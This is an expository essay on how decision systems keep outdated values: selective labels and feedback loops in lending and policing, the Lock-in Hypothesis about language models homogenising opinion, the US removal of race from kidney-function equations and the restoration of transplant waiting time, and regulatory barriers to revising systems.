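For reviewing decisions about loans, jobs and housing, a model whose training text ends in 1999 or 2010 would be more useful than one whose text ends in 1913. Researchers in finance have built models with these later cut-offs so that they can test forecasts of events that are not covered in the training text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of chat models, each trained only on text available before a set date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar series, with each model labeled by its cut-off year.

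The housing association could give its 300 files to two models from the same series, one trained on text up to, say, 1999 and the other on text up to 2024. Suppose the 1999 model rejects 110 more files when the applicant is unmarried, and the 2024 model rejects 10 more. The association's own model, with 30 extra rejections, would be a fifth of the way from the newer model to the older one. The association could use this as a rough scale for judging its model, and repeat the comparison for other attitudes.

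The scale would be only as reliable as the two models behind it. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest of the models with recent yearly cut-offs have about 4 billion parameters, so they may be poor at screening tenants whatever their values. The association should first test the two models on files that both standards would decide the same way. If the 1999 model rejected couples with excellent references as often as couples who had never paid their rent, its 110 extra rejections would be poor evidence of how a landlord decided in 1999.

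## Does retraining remove old values or entrench them?

An institution that finds an outdated value in its system will usually want to retrain it on newer cases. But the system has often helped decide which cases the institution records and how they turn out, so the new data may contain the old value too.

### What a lender never sees

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 80 percent. Its files cover 1,000 married borrowers, 900 of whom repaid, and 100 divorced borrowers, 60 of whom repaid. The divorced borrowers repaid less often because loan officers back then disapproved of divorce and gave them harsh terms. Today everyone gets the same terms, and 90 percent of each group would repay. Each year 800 married and 200 divorced people apply, and at the end of each year the lender retrains its rule on all its files.

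| | Married borrowers who repaid | Divorced borrowers who repaid | Estimate for divorced applicants | Good divorced applicants refused so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 of 1,000 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0 |
| After round 1 | 1,620 of 1,800 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 180 |
| After round 2 | 2,340 of 2,600 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 360 |
| After round 3 | 3,060 of 3,400 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 540 |

The lender refuses every divorced applicant, so it never sees another divorced borrower repay, and retraining leaves its estimate at 60 percent. Its forecasts for the people it accepts are exactly right every year. If it had accepted everyone for one year, 180 of the 200 divorced applicants would have repaid. Retraining would then have raised its estimate to 240 out of 300, or 80 percent, and it would have approved divorced applicants from then on.

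Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects employers, because a firm sees interview results only for the candidates it interviews, as *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) points out.

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated 12 rounds of lending and retraining. One group made up 15 percent of applicants, and the first training set left out every member of that group who had repaid. The system never approved anyone from the group, whereas a system that started with representative data approved 59 percent of them. The usual accuracy check missed the problem because it covers only accepted applicants. It measures how often a model ranks a good borrower above a bad one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The faulty system scored 0.795 among accepted applicants but 0.671 among all applicants, while the sound system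 scored 0.779 and 0.777. In another simulation, a single change to the approval threshold permanently excluded a group, so a lender that becomes cautious during a recession could exclude people long after the recession ends.

Retraining can make a rule worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay, but the starting rule slightly favors one-tenth of them and refuses the rest. The lender sees repayment data only for the favored tenth, all of whom repay. When it retrains, the rule's single weight jumps to the highest value allowed, although the right value is zero. In a separate lending simulation, adding data from earlier versions of the rule made almost no difference.

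### When a rule produces its own evidence

A lender that accepts everyone can still be misled, because a higher interest rate can push borrowers into default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "performative" for predictions that influence their own outcomes in this way.

Suppose 6 percent of divorced borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges them more if it predicts more defaults, and the extra interest raises the actual default rate by half a point for each percentage point of predicted risk. If the lender predicts 20 percent, 16 percent default. It retrains and predicts 16 percent, and then 14 percent default. Further rounds give 13 percent, then 12.5 percent, approaching 12 percent. A prediction of 12 percent produces 12 percent defaults, so retraining no longer changes the prediction.

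Perdomo and colleagues call a decision rule performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it helped to produce. Let θ stand for the rule's weights and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. A rule with weights θ* is stable if no other weights would have a lower average error on D(θ*).

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that repeated retraining converges on a single stable rule if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's weights shift by one unit, β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change as the data or the weights change, and γ is the least curvature of the error as the weights change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If a lender measures error as the squared gap between forecast and outcome, β and γ are equal, so only ε matters. Suppose each percentage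 point in the lender's forecast adds 0.5 points to the actual default rate. Then ε is 0.5, and the distance halves with each retraining. If each predicted point added 1.2 points instead, the forecast would climb with every retraining.

Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. If everyone defaults when the lender predicts a low risk, and nobody does when it predicts a high one, each retraining will reverse the previous forecast. Large models generally lack the simple error curve that the theorem requires, though *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still converge under different assumptions about how people respond.

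Retraining can converge on a bad rule. At 12 percent, the lender's forecasts match the outcomes and the mix of applicants stays the same, so neither the accuracy check nor the population stability index raises an alarm. Yet the surcharge causes half the defaults. The lender could discover this only by comparing these borrowers with similar people who paid the ordinary rate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under a further condition, a stable rule is close to the one with the lowest error on the data it produces. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable rule has the highest error of any rule.

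The theory also assumes that the same rule produces the same data whenever the lender uses it. If the labels are loan officers' judgments and the officers change their minds about divorce, that assumption fails, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining will keep up with them.

Much of the early work on such loops concerned predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated one such program, PredPol, for drug crime in Oakland. They found that it kept sending police back to the same neighborhoods and that its predictions diverged from the true crime rate. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained this mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, with odds that depend on the crimes recorded in each, and records only the crimes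 she finds. If she finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, she eventually spends all her time in the second. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but does not remove it. Those who challenged the Home Office's visa-sorting tool made a similar argument about visa refusals.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Language models could create a wider feedback loop, because people learn opinions from them and developers train new models on what people write and prefer. *ProgressGym*'s Coevolve task simulated this mutual influence. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that the loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. They support this with a mathematical model, simulations and records of real conversations.

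The mathematical model can describe 50 loan officers and one language model, all estimating how often divorced borrowers default. Each officer keeps seeing new cases and combines what she learns with the language model's estimate, while the language model combines the officers' estimates into its own. Each officer treats the language model's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The language model then learns from the officers' updated estimates, and everyone counts the same opinion again.

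Lock-in requires both this feedback and too much trust. Let N be the size of the group, including the model, λ₁ the weight the model gives each officer's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each officer gives the model's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to converge on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and has no chance of doing so if it is greater than 1. With 50 officers and both weights at 0.2, the product is 2, so the influence of old opinions doubles each time they go around the loop. New cases add evidence only at a steady rate and cannot keep up. With both weights at 0.1, the product is 0.5, and old errors fade.

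This condition for lock-in is easy to meet, but the proof assumes that nobody notices the double counting or checks the model against an outside source. People may also trust a model less when it represents a larger group, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. A default rate has a true value, but there may be no true answer to whether divorce should affect the price of a loan. For such questions, the proof supports a weaker conclusion, that people can become more and more confident without any new reasons.

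In the simulations, 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with different opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the others then revised their views. On each of the four topics, which included whether population decline will benefit future generations, opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale.

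Later studies make these simulations less convincing as evidence about people. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that the variance of simulated agents' opinions fell by 44 percent over ten rounds even when each agent ran alone, compared with 70 to 86 percent in groups. Much of the convergence therefore seems to come from the language model itself. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 391 people who had read comments on three topics. The models took neutral positions too often, and changed their views more often than people did but by smaller amounts. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an earlier story-revision experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance.

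### Conversations with ChatGPT

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 users over a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and focused on the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity was the typical size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts. A larger size means the conversations are more diverse.

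Qiu and colleagues first tested whether the diversity of users' messages fell over time. On the value-related concepts, it fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. They then tested whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model. By the main measure, it did at all three switches they could study, though the other measures gave mixed results for one switch. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of diversity declined after switches, but only two declines were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as "partially supporting the hypothesis" and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

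One possible reason is that different people were using the website. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals barely changed their habits. The overall trends came mostly from newcomers who used the chatbot differently. They also found that WildChat has an unusual number of expert users and automated requests. Qiu and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they removed many of the automated requests and compared active users with themselves, though WildChat identifies people only by internet address. Hicke and Tomlinson also studied the tasks people set, not the values they expressed.

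Even if the new versions caused the drops, researchers would also need evidence that a new version had absorbed opinions its predecessor had spread to show a loop. A new version might give more uniform answers for an unrelated technical reason, and users' follow-up messages would then become more uniform too. In that case, the model would be influencing users without their earlier messages having influenced the model.

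Other studies of real use point in different directions. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, obtained the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people and found that each person's range of topics grew, from about 1.0 on a standard index in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. People can ask about more subjects while coming to agree with one another on each, so this finding contradicts Qiu and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. Karnam and colleagues also found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent, which gives the model more opportunity to influence them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that submissions in a setting with leaderboards became more alike in syntax but not noticeably in meaning.

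Such a loop is possible, but nobody has shown that retrained language models have locked in a population's values. The case is stronger for lenders and employers, because they do not see outcomes for the people they reject.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is for the lender to accept at random some applicants it would otherwise refuse. If the lender in the first example accepts 10 percent of its divorced applicants, it gains 20 new borrowers a year, of whom 18 repay. If the old files still count in full, its estimate of their repayment rate takes ten years to reach 80 percent, or a century if it accepts only 1 percent of these applicants. The lender should therefore also give the old cases less weight. If the true rate were still 60 percent, 18 repayments out of 20 would have less than a 1 percent chance, so a single year of new cases is already strong evidence that the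 rate has changed.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $500 and a default costs it $2,000. If 90 percent of borrowers repay, the 20 loans make $5,000. If the old estimate of 60 percent was right, the loans lose $10,000, and eight people have defaults on their records that a refusal would have prevented. In the simulation by Chien and colleagues, accepting 1 percent of refused applicants raised the system's true score from 0.671 to 0.738, but the system still approved only 15 percent of the excluded group over the 12 rounds. They add that random approval treats identical people differently, which might be acceptable in lending but could violate defendants' constitutional right to equal treatment.

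Lenders can instead estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. This is cheaper, but Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that it improved forecasts only modestly. They could check this because they had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random. Valdrighi and colleagues propose preparing for the worst plausible outcome among refused applicants. In their simulation, this came close to the results of a lender that saw every outcome. But the method requires knowing how much repayment can differ between similar people, which lenders cannot learn from records of accepted applicants alone.

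Another remedy is to leave some cases unscored. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms would have a heart attack, but a hospital's risk score leads doctors to treat them and only 10 have one. If the hospital retrains the score on these records, the new score will rate such patients as fairly low risk, and doctors may stop treating them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggests choosing some patients at random, much as in a clinical trial, and retraining on them without ever calculating their scores. The hospital cannot simply use patients who received a score but no treatment. The unscored patients lose the benefit of the score, so *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) adds that the group should be large enough to produce a good model but small enough to limit how many patients go unprotected.

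Developers of language models could try to filter model-written text out of their training data. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), several studies have found that models lose more diversity when they train on other models' output. But the paper attributes the uniformity of models' answers mainly to the later stages of training, which filtering would not change. The text most certain to be human was also written before chatbots became common, so relying on it would train new models on older values. Newer human writing may repeat opinions that people picked up from a chatbot.

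The effect of retraining also depends on whether users share one model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which users' language ends up least diverse when a single LLM keeps relearning from all of them, and most diverse when LLMs adapt to each user. Qiu and colleagues object that personalization replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both claims could be true, since a population can stay varied while each person in it becomes harder to persuade.

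The remaining remedy is to collect new judgments that do not depend on the system's past decisions. The lender would draw files from all applicants, including those it refused, and remove the system's recommendation and the original decision. If three reviewers each spent ten minutes per file on 1,000 files, the work would take 500 hours and cost $20,000 at $40 an hour. New judgments address changed values more directly than random acceptance does, because repayment records do not reflect changes in moral opinion. Reviewers who have worked with the system for years may still judge by its standards, so at least some reviewers should come from elsewhere.

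### When retraining helps

Ordinary retraining works well when the system has data on the outcomes it predicted wrongly and has little influence over them. For example, it can correct a lender's estimates after a recession. A lender that has been refusing good applicants has to accept some of them before retraining, so that it can record whether they repay. If the lender's own surcharge causes defaults, it needs records from similar borrowers who did not pay the surcharge.

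When the public comes to reject penalizing loan applicants for being divorced, a lender cannot remove the penalty by retraining on its old records alone. It can retrain on new judgments from people who have reconsidered the question without seeing the system's answer, but it must give those judgments enough weight to overcome the old ones. Removing the penalty by hand may be quicker if the lender knows exactly which penalty to drop and can edit the rule. It should still start collecting new loan outcomes when it does this, or the next version will learn from the old records to avoid the same people.

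## What happens when institutions revise an old rule?

Between 2021 and 2023, American kidney medicine removed one factor from a formula by hand, as a lender might remove its divorce penalty. It then tried to give patients back the time they had lost under the old formula. Researchers could measure the results because the US transplant system records every candidate and every transplant.

### The kidney-function equation

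Doctors judge kidneys by how fast they filter the blood, which is called the glomerular filtration rate. Measuring it directly means giving the patient a tracer and timing how quickly the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Researchers measured the rate in thousands of study participants and fitted an equation that predicted it from creatinine, age, sex and race (Black or not Black). Unlike the program at St George's, the equation was fitted to physical measurements rather than people's opinions.

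On average, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured filtration rate, and the fitting procedure turned this difference into a multiplier. For a man with raised creatinine, the version published in 2009 estimated the rate as 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, and multiplied the result by about 1.16 if he was Black. A 50-year-old man with creatinine of 3.69 milligrams per deciliter therefore had an estimated rate of 18.0 if he was not Black and 20.9 if he was.

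Because of that difference, he could lose years of waiting time, which is one of the main factors that decide who gets the next kidney. Under the rule set out in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023), an adult starts to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once he is registered with an estimate of 20 or lower, or when he begins dialysis, whichever is earlier. The man with 18.0 could start at once, while the Black man had to wait until his kidneys worsened to the point where the formula without the multiplier would have given 17.2.

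The multiplier was even larger in the first widely used equation, from 1999, which added 21 percent. Its developers justified this by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who later allowed for height, weight and body composition still found almost 9 percent more creatinine in Black patients, so muscle does not explain the difference, and race was a proxy for something nobody had identified.

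### From criticism to repair

Critics argued that race is a social category and that a yes-or-no question about it ignores the variety of people who would answer yes. They also pointed out that the equation made Black Americans' kidneys look healthier, even though Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which in 2021 recommended a new equation without race.

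The new equation's developers refitted the whole formula rather than just deleting the multiplier, so everyone's estimates changed. Under the old equation, a 50-year-old man could start waiting when his creatinine reached about 3.4 if he was not Black and 3.8 if he was. Under the new one, the threshold is about 3.6 for both. Black patients therefore qualify earlier than before, and other patients slightly later.

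The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based estimates on 27 July 2022. The ban alone did little to change who was waiting. Howell found that the Black share of new registrations rose only from 29.4 percent in the year before the ban to 30.1 percent in the year after. The ban also did nothing for people already on the list. Someone whose estimate had been 20.9 in 2019 was still behind people with the same creatinine who had started waiting in 2019.

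In December 2022 OPTN's board voted unanimously to restore the lost waiting time. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that every kidney program had from 5 January 2023 to 3 January 2024 to notify its patients, search its list for Black candidates whom the old equation had held back, and apply for a correction. Obayemi and colleagues describe how staff at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago did this. Laboratories had often printed two estimates, one for African Americans and one for everybody else. Staff looked for the oldest result in which the estimate for African Americans was above 20 and the other was not, and sent it to be verified. OPTN then moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test.

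The correction is generous in one respect. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient had the same creatinine in 2018, but their doctors did not refer them for a transplant until 2020. The white patient's waiting time starts in 2020 unless he was already on dialysis, while the Black patient's now starts in 2018. The correction assumes that the Black patient's doctor would have referred him promptly if the estimate had been 18.0 instead of 20.9. Nobody can check that, but the higher estimate did give the doctor less reason to refer him. The assumption may help explain the largest corrections, which reached 21 years.

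### What the repair achieved

Rohan Khazanchi, a doctor in Boston, and colleagues evaluated the order in a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that the study covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1 percent of them Black. Hospitals had restored waiting time to 21,119 people. The median gain was 1.7 years, compared with a national average wait of three to five years. By June 2025, 7,484 of these patients (about 35 percent) had received a kidney.

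The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the transplant rate before a policy begins and another to the rate afterwards, then measures the jump between them and any change in slope. The rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and by 0.6 among all other candidates, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Both rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month.

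Over the 30 months to June 2025, that decline totals 3.0, more than half of the initial gain. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund explains that the policy repaid a historical debt, which has now been settled. A one-time credit does run out as its holders receive kidneys, but the rate fell just as fast among candidates who had received no credit, so another factor probably contributed too.

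A donated kidney can go to only one person, so the extra transplants for Black candidates could have meant fewer for the others. The others outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, and if the extra transplants had come entirely at their expense, they would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. The study found no such fall. However, the overall transplant rate rose during the study period, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Other candidates may therefore have missed part of an increase they would otherwise have had, which is still a disadvantage, though easier to accept than a fall.

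The study was not a randomized trial, so another change that favored Black candidates at about the same time could have caused some of the jump. The ban on race-based estimates, introduced only five months earlier, is the most obvious possibility. The corrections also went through gradually. Monthly counts in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) show that only 598 of the first year's 14,701 corrections had gone through by the end of March 2023, so most of the effect must have built up later in the year.

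A separate analysis supports the main result. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) followed 166,099 adults and adjusted for differences such as age, diagnosis and time on dialysis. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list fell at about the same pace in both groups, so there was no sign yet that the policy had saved lives.

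### The patients it missed

Roughly a third of Black candidates got waiting time back. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports fewer than one in three, though the study's totals work out to about 37 percent. Many of the rest were never eligible, for instance because they first learned they were ill when their kidneys failed and they needed emergency dialysis. An unknown number of others were eligible but had no test result to prove it.

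The national list identified 274 of Northwestern's Black patients as possible candidates for a correction. Of these, 109 gained waiting time, and staff could find no qualifying test result for 104. The review came too late for the other 61, who had died, left the list or already had a transplant. Depending on how many of the 104 were eligible, the review missed between zero and 49 percent of the eligible patients still waiting. Obayemi and colleagues suspect that many of the 104 had been tested at clinics and emergency rooms whose records the hospital could not see.

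Patients who could afford regular care were more likely to have old results on file. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher interviewed in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026), thinks this gave them an advantage in getting their waiting times corrected as well. He also found that the share of patients with corrections varied between hospitals, either because some hospitals searched harder or because their patients had better records. The order could not help people whose doctors never referred them, since they had no waiting time to correct.

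By January 2024, all 230 active kidney programs had certified that their reviews were finished, but OPTN's compliance committee concluded that hospitals still needed clearer instructions. In *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee proposed that each hospital write down which records it searches, how it confirms a patient's race, and how it tells patients the result. Hospitals mostly accepted this for new patients but objected to going back and notifying everyone registered since January 2024, which they said would take staff away from other work. The committee kept the requirement but gave hospitals a year to meet it. The board approved the proposal in June 2025.

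The rule about confirming race is awkward but hard to avoid. A Black patient whom a hospital has registered as white will never come up for review, so OPTN has to keep recording race to undo the harm caused by using it. Similarly, a lender that deleted marital status from its files when it dropped the divorce penalty could not find the people it had overcharged.

Some patients have gone to court instead. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran proceed with a discrimination suit against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that has long run much of the transplant system (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). In another case, a judge was considering whether patients nationwide could sue UNOS and a Los Angeles hospital as a class (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring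 suit*). Such suits could discourage other institutions from attempting a repair, because a repair produces a list of the people harmed and how much each of them lost. But an institution that leaves the old rule in place continues to harm people, even if it doesn't record who they are.

### A change in values or in evidence?

OPTN justifies the repair by saying that the old equation made some Black patients look healthier than they were. The evidence for this is less clear than the policy suggests. *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a page from NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute, compares the equations with direct measurements in patients whose data the developers had not used to build them. Cystatin C, in the table, is another substance whose level in the blood rises as the kidneys fail.

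| Equation | Median error, Black patients | Median error, others | Within 30% of the true rate, Black patients | Within 30% of the true rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Cystatin C without race (2012) | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 84.6% | 88.9% |
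| Both substances without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

For Black patients, the new creatinine equation replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size. It also increased the error for everyone else, so the gap between the groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to 7.6 points. Delanaye (2024) objects that the equation errs in opposite directions for the two groups by design. But the gap between the groups in the share of estimates within 30 percent of the true value shrank from 4.4 percentage points to 0.7. Someone has to decide which measure of equality matters before using the data to judge which equation is fairer.

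The figures are also weak evidence about people close to the cut-off for a transplant, because only 14 of the 579 Black patients in this comparison had a measured rate below 30. In records of 33,889 other people whose doctors had ordered a direct measurement, the old equation's estimates for Black patients were typically about 1.3 points too low, rather than too high.

Obayemi and colleagues recount that the task force's work became known as a "duel over accuracy". Some participants thought that dropping race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought that sorting patients into two races had been unscientific. New data did not decide the matter. The developers fitted the 2021 creatinine equation to the same ten studies as the 2009 one. By 2012 they had also published the equation based on cystatin C, which leaves out race and has almost no median error in either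 group, but few laboratories had adopted it.

The standard changed most. Doctors came to think that race should not enter the calculation if an alternative was accurate enough, and that delaying a Black patient's transplant was a worse mistake than referring her a little early. An accuracy check would not have prompted this revision, since by some measures the old equation did better. Evidence still mattered because it showed that the loss of accuracy was tolerable and that measuring cystatin C could reduce it. NIDDK recommends measuring both creatinine and cystatin C where possible, especially when a result is near a cut-off. This matters because estimates also guide prescriptions. A doctor may withhold a useful drug if the estimate is too low, or prescribe one that failing kidneys cannot handle if it is too high.

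### Rules that changed more slowly

OPTN took longer to revise a similar formula of its own. It rates donated kidneys on an index that predicts how soon each will fail after transplant. Until 31 October 2024, more than two years after the ban on race-based estimates for recipients, the index rated kidneys from Black donors as riskier, raising their scores by up to 20 percent. It also penalized kidneys from donors with hepatitis C. OPTN (2025) gives different reasons for dropping the two penalties. The facts about hepatitis C had changed, because better drugs had made the results for those kidneys similar to those for other kidneys. OPTN dropped the race penalty on the grounds that race is a poor proxy for genetic variation, which was already true when it adopted the index. The revision cannot recover any usable kidneys that hospitals discarded because of their scores.

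Lung-function testing has been even slower to change. A machine measures how much air a patient can blow out, and software compares this with the volume expected for someone of the same age, height and sex. For decades, the software also lowered the expected volume for Black patients, often by 10 to 15 percent. Suppose a man blows out 3.0 liters and his expected volume is 4.0 liters, which gives a result of 75 percent. Lowering the expected volume by 15 percent, to 3.4 liters, raises his result to 88 percent. A clinic that treats anything below 80 percent as impaired would diagnose him only without the adjustment.

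The American Thoracic Society recommended lung-function equations that leave out race in 2023, but it could not order hospitals to use them. In New York City, eight institutions in a coalition against race-based algorithms chose to revise their lung tests, and five were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society. Hospitals around Philadelphia did not agree to phase out race adjustments in lung, kidney and obstetric tools until October 2024, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Health system coalition ends use of race-based algorithms* reports. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties moving away from such tools.

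The California Health Care Foundation blames the delays on divided responsibility, because clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of a clinical rule. In contrast, kidney transplants had an authority that could set the same deadline for 230 programs. Lung tests also affect more kinds of decisions. A lower result might qualify a Black miner for disability payments and disqualify his son from a job as a firefighter, so not everyone harmed by the old rule gains from the new one. There is also no national waiting list to show what each patient lost.

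American mortgages show how an old rule can survive because so many businesses depend on it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders, required the same generation of FICO credit scores for about two decades. Those scores did not include rent payments, which put people who had never borrowed at a disadvantage. Newer scores can include rent when landlords report it. In 2018, Congress told the companies' regulator to set up a process for approving other scores. The regulator approved two in 2022, but only announced in July 2025 that lenders could use one of them. Lenders, insurers and investors had all based their prices on the old scores, so none of them could easily switch alone.

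### When revising a system brings new duties

The law can make revising a system more expensive than leaving it alone. The EU AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market in December 2027, but a system loses the exemption if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Legislators often include exemptions like this because it seems unfair to impose new requirements on products that were lawful when people bought them. But because the exemption lasts as long as the design does, it gives institutions a reason to keep old rules.

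Suppose a European lender wants to spend €20,000 in 2028 rebuilding its credit model so that divorce no longer affects the result. If the rebuild counts as a significant change, the lender loses its exemption and must spend another €200,000 to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Losing the exemption makes the correction 11 times as expensive, which gives a manager who was already inclined to put off a review a respectable reason to do so.

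The incentive is weaker for small corrections. The Act's preamble roughly equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Removing a single surcharge from an editable file would probably not qualify, while retraining the whole model might. This test is hard to apply to exempt systems because nobody assessed them under the Act, so no changes were planned for. A cautious lender may avoid even a small correction if its lawyers cannot promise that the system will stay exempt. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, still apply to exempt systems, so a rejected applicant can challenge a decision.

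Legislators could reduce the problem by ending the exemption on a fixed date for everyone, as they did for public authorities. They could also let institutions that document the change correct an outdated value without losing the exemption. This second option would need a narrow definition of a moral correction, because providers could otherwise describe any upgrade as one.

### Approving planned changes in advance

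In the United States, a company normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device, and may need it again for each important change. A law passed in December 2022 lets the company ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

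For example, a company that makes a program for ranking emergency patients might plan to retrain it every year on recent cases. The company could promise to release a new version only if it still identified at least 95 percent of patients who needed urgent care, both overall and in each age group. If a retrained version reached 97 percent overall but only 91 percent among patients over 80, the company would have to keep the old version or apply for permission in the usual way.

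The EU Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. If the provider described a change in its original assessment, making that change later does not count as a substantial modification. This helps providers of new systems, who can plan for revision from the start, but it does not help the lender, whose exempt system predates the Act.

Advance approval works best for changed cases and changed facts, because a company can predict that its data will become outdated even if it does not know how. Changed values are harder to plan for. A developer in 2009 could have promised to drop race from the kidney equation once another marker was accurate enough without it, but only if she already saw race as a problem. The tests in a plan can also become outdated. The program for emergency patients must perform equally well in each age group because its maker thought of age, but it could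 pass that test every year while doing badly for patients who speak little English.

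## Who decides which values are outdated?

OPTN had the authority to decide, for every transplant program in the country, that race should not count. It is much less clear who should make such a judgment for most decisions about loans, jobs and bail, or on what grounds.

### What measurement leaves open

Suppose a test shows that a lender's system still follows the old view of divorce in nearly all the cases where public opinion has changed. The lender's manager and a divorced borrower could both accept this result. But the manager could still argue that the public has become too indulgent and that the judgments in the old files were sounder. Hiring more reviewers would make the result more precise, but it wouldn't settle whether the manager is right.

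*Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, explains that judging that a society has made moral progress requires plausible criteria for what counts as better, as well as good evidence that the change happened. A test of a decision rule supplies only evidence, not the criteria.

The word "outdated" covers two different faults. A value is transient if people will soon abandon it, and mistaken if they have good reason to. A value can have one fault without the other. Acceptance of slavery was mistaken but lasted for thousands of years, and a sound value can lose support within a decade.

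### Two accounts of moral progress

Moody-Adams (1999) argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* that people make progress in their moral beliefs by better understanding the moral concepts they already have, and progress in practice by building that understanding into their behavior and institutions. On this account, the lender's critics don't need a new value. The lender already claims to care about fairness, and they can argue that charging people for having divorced was always unfair.

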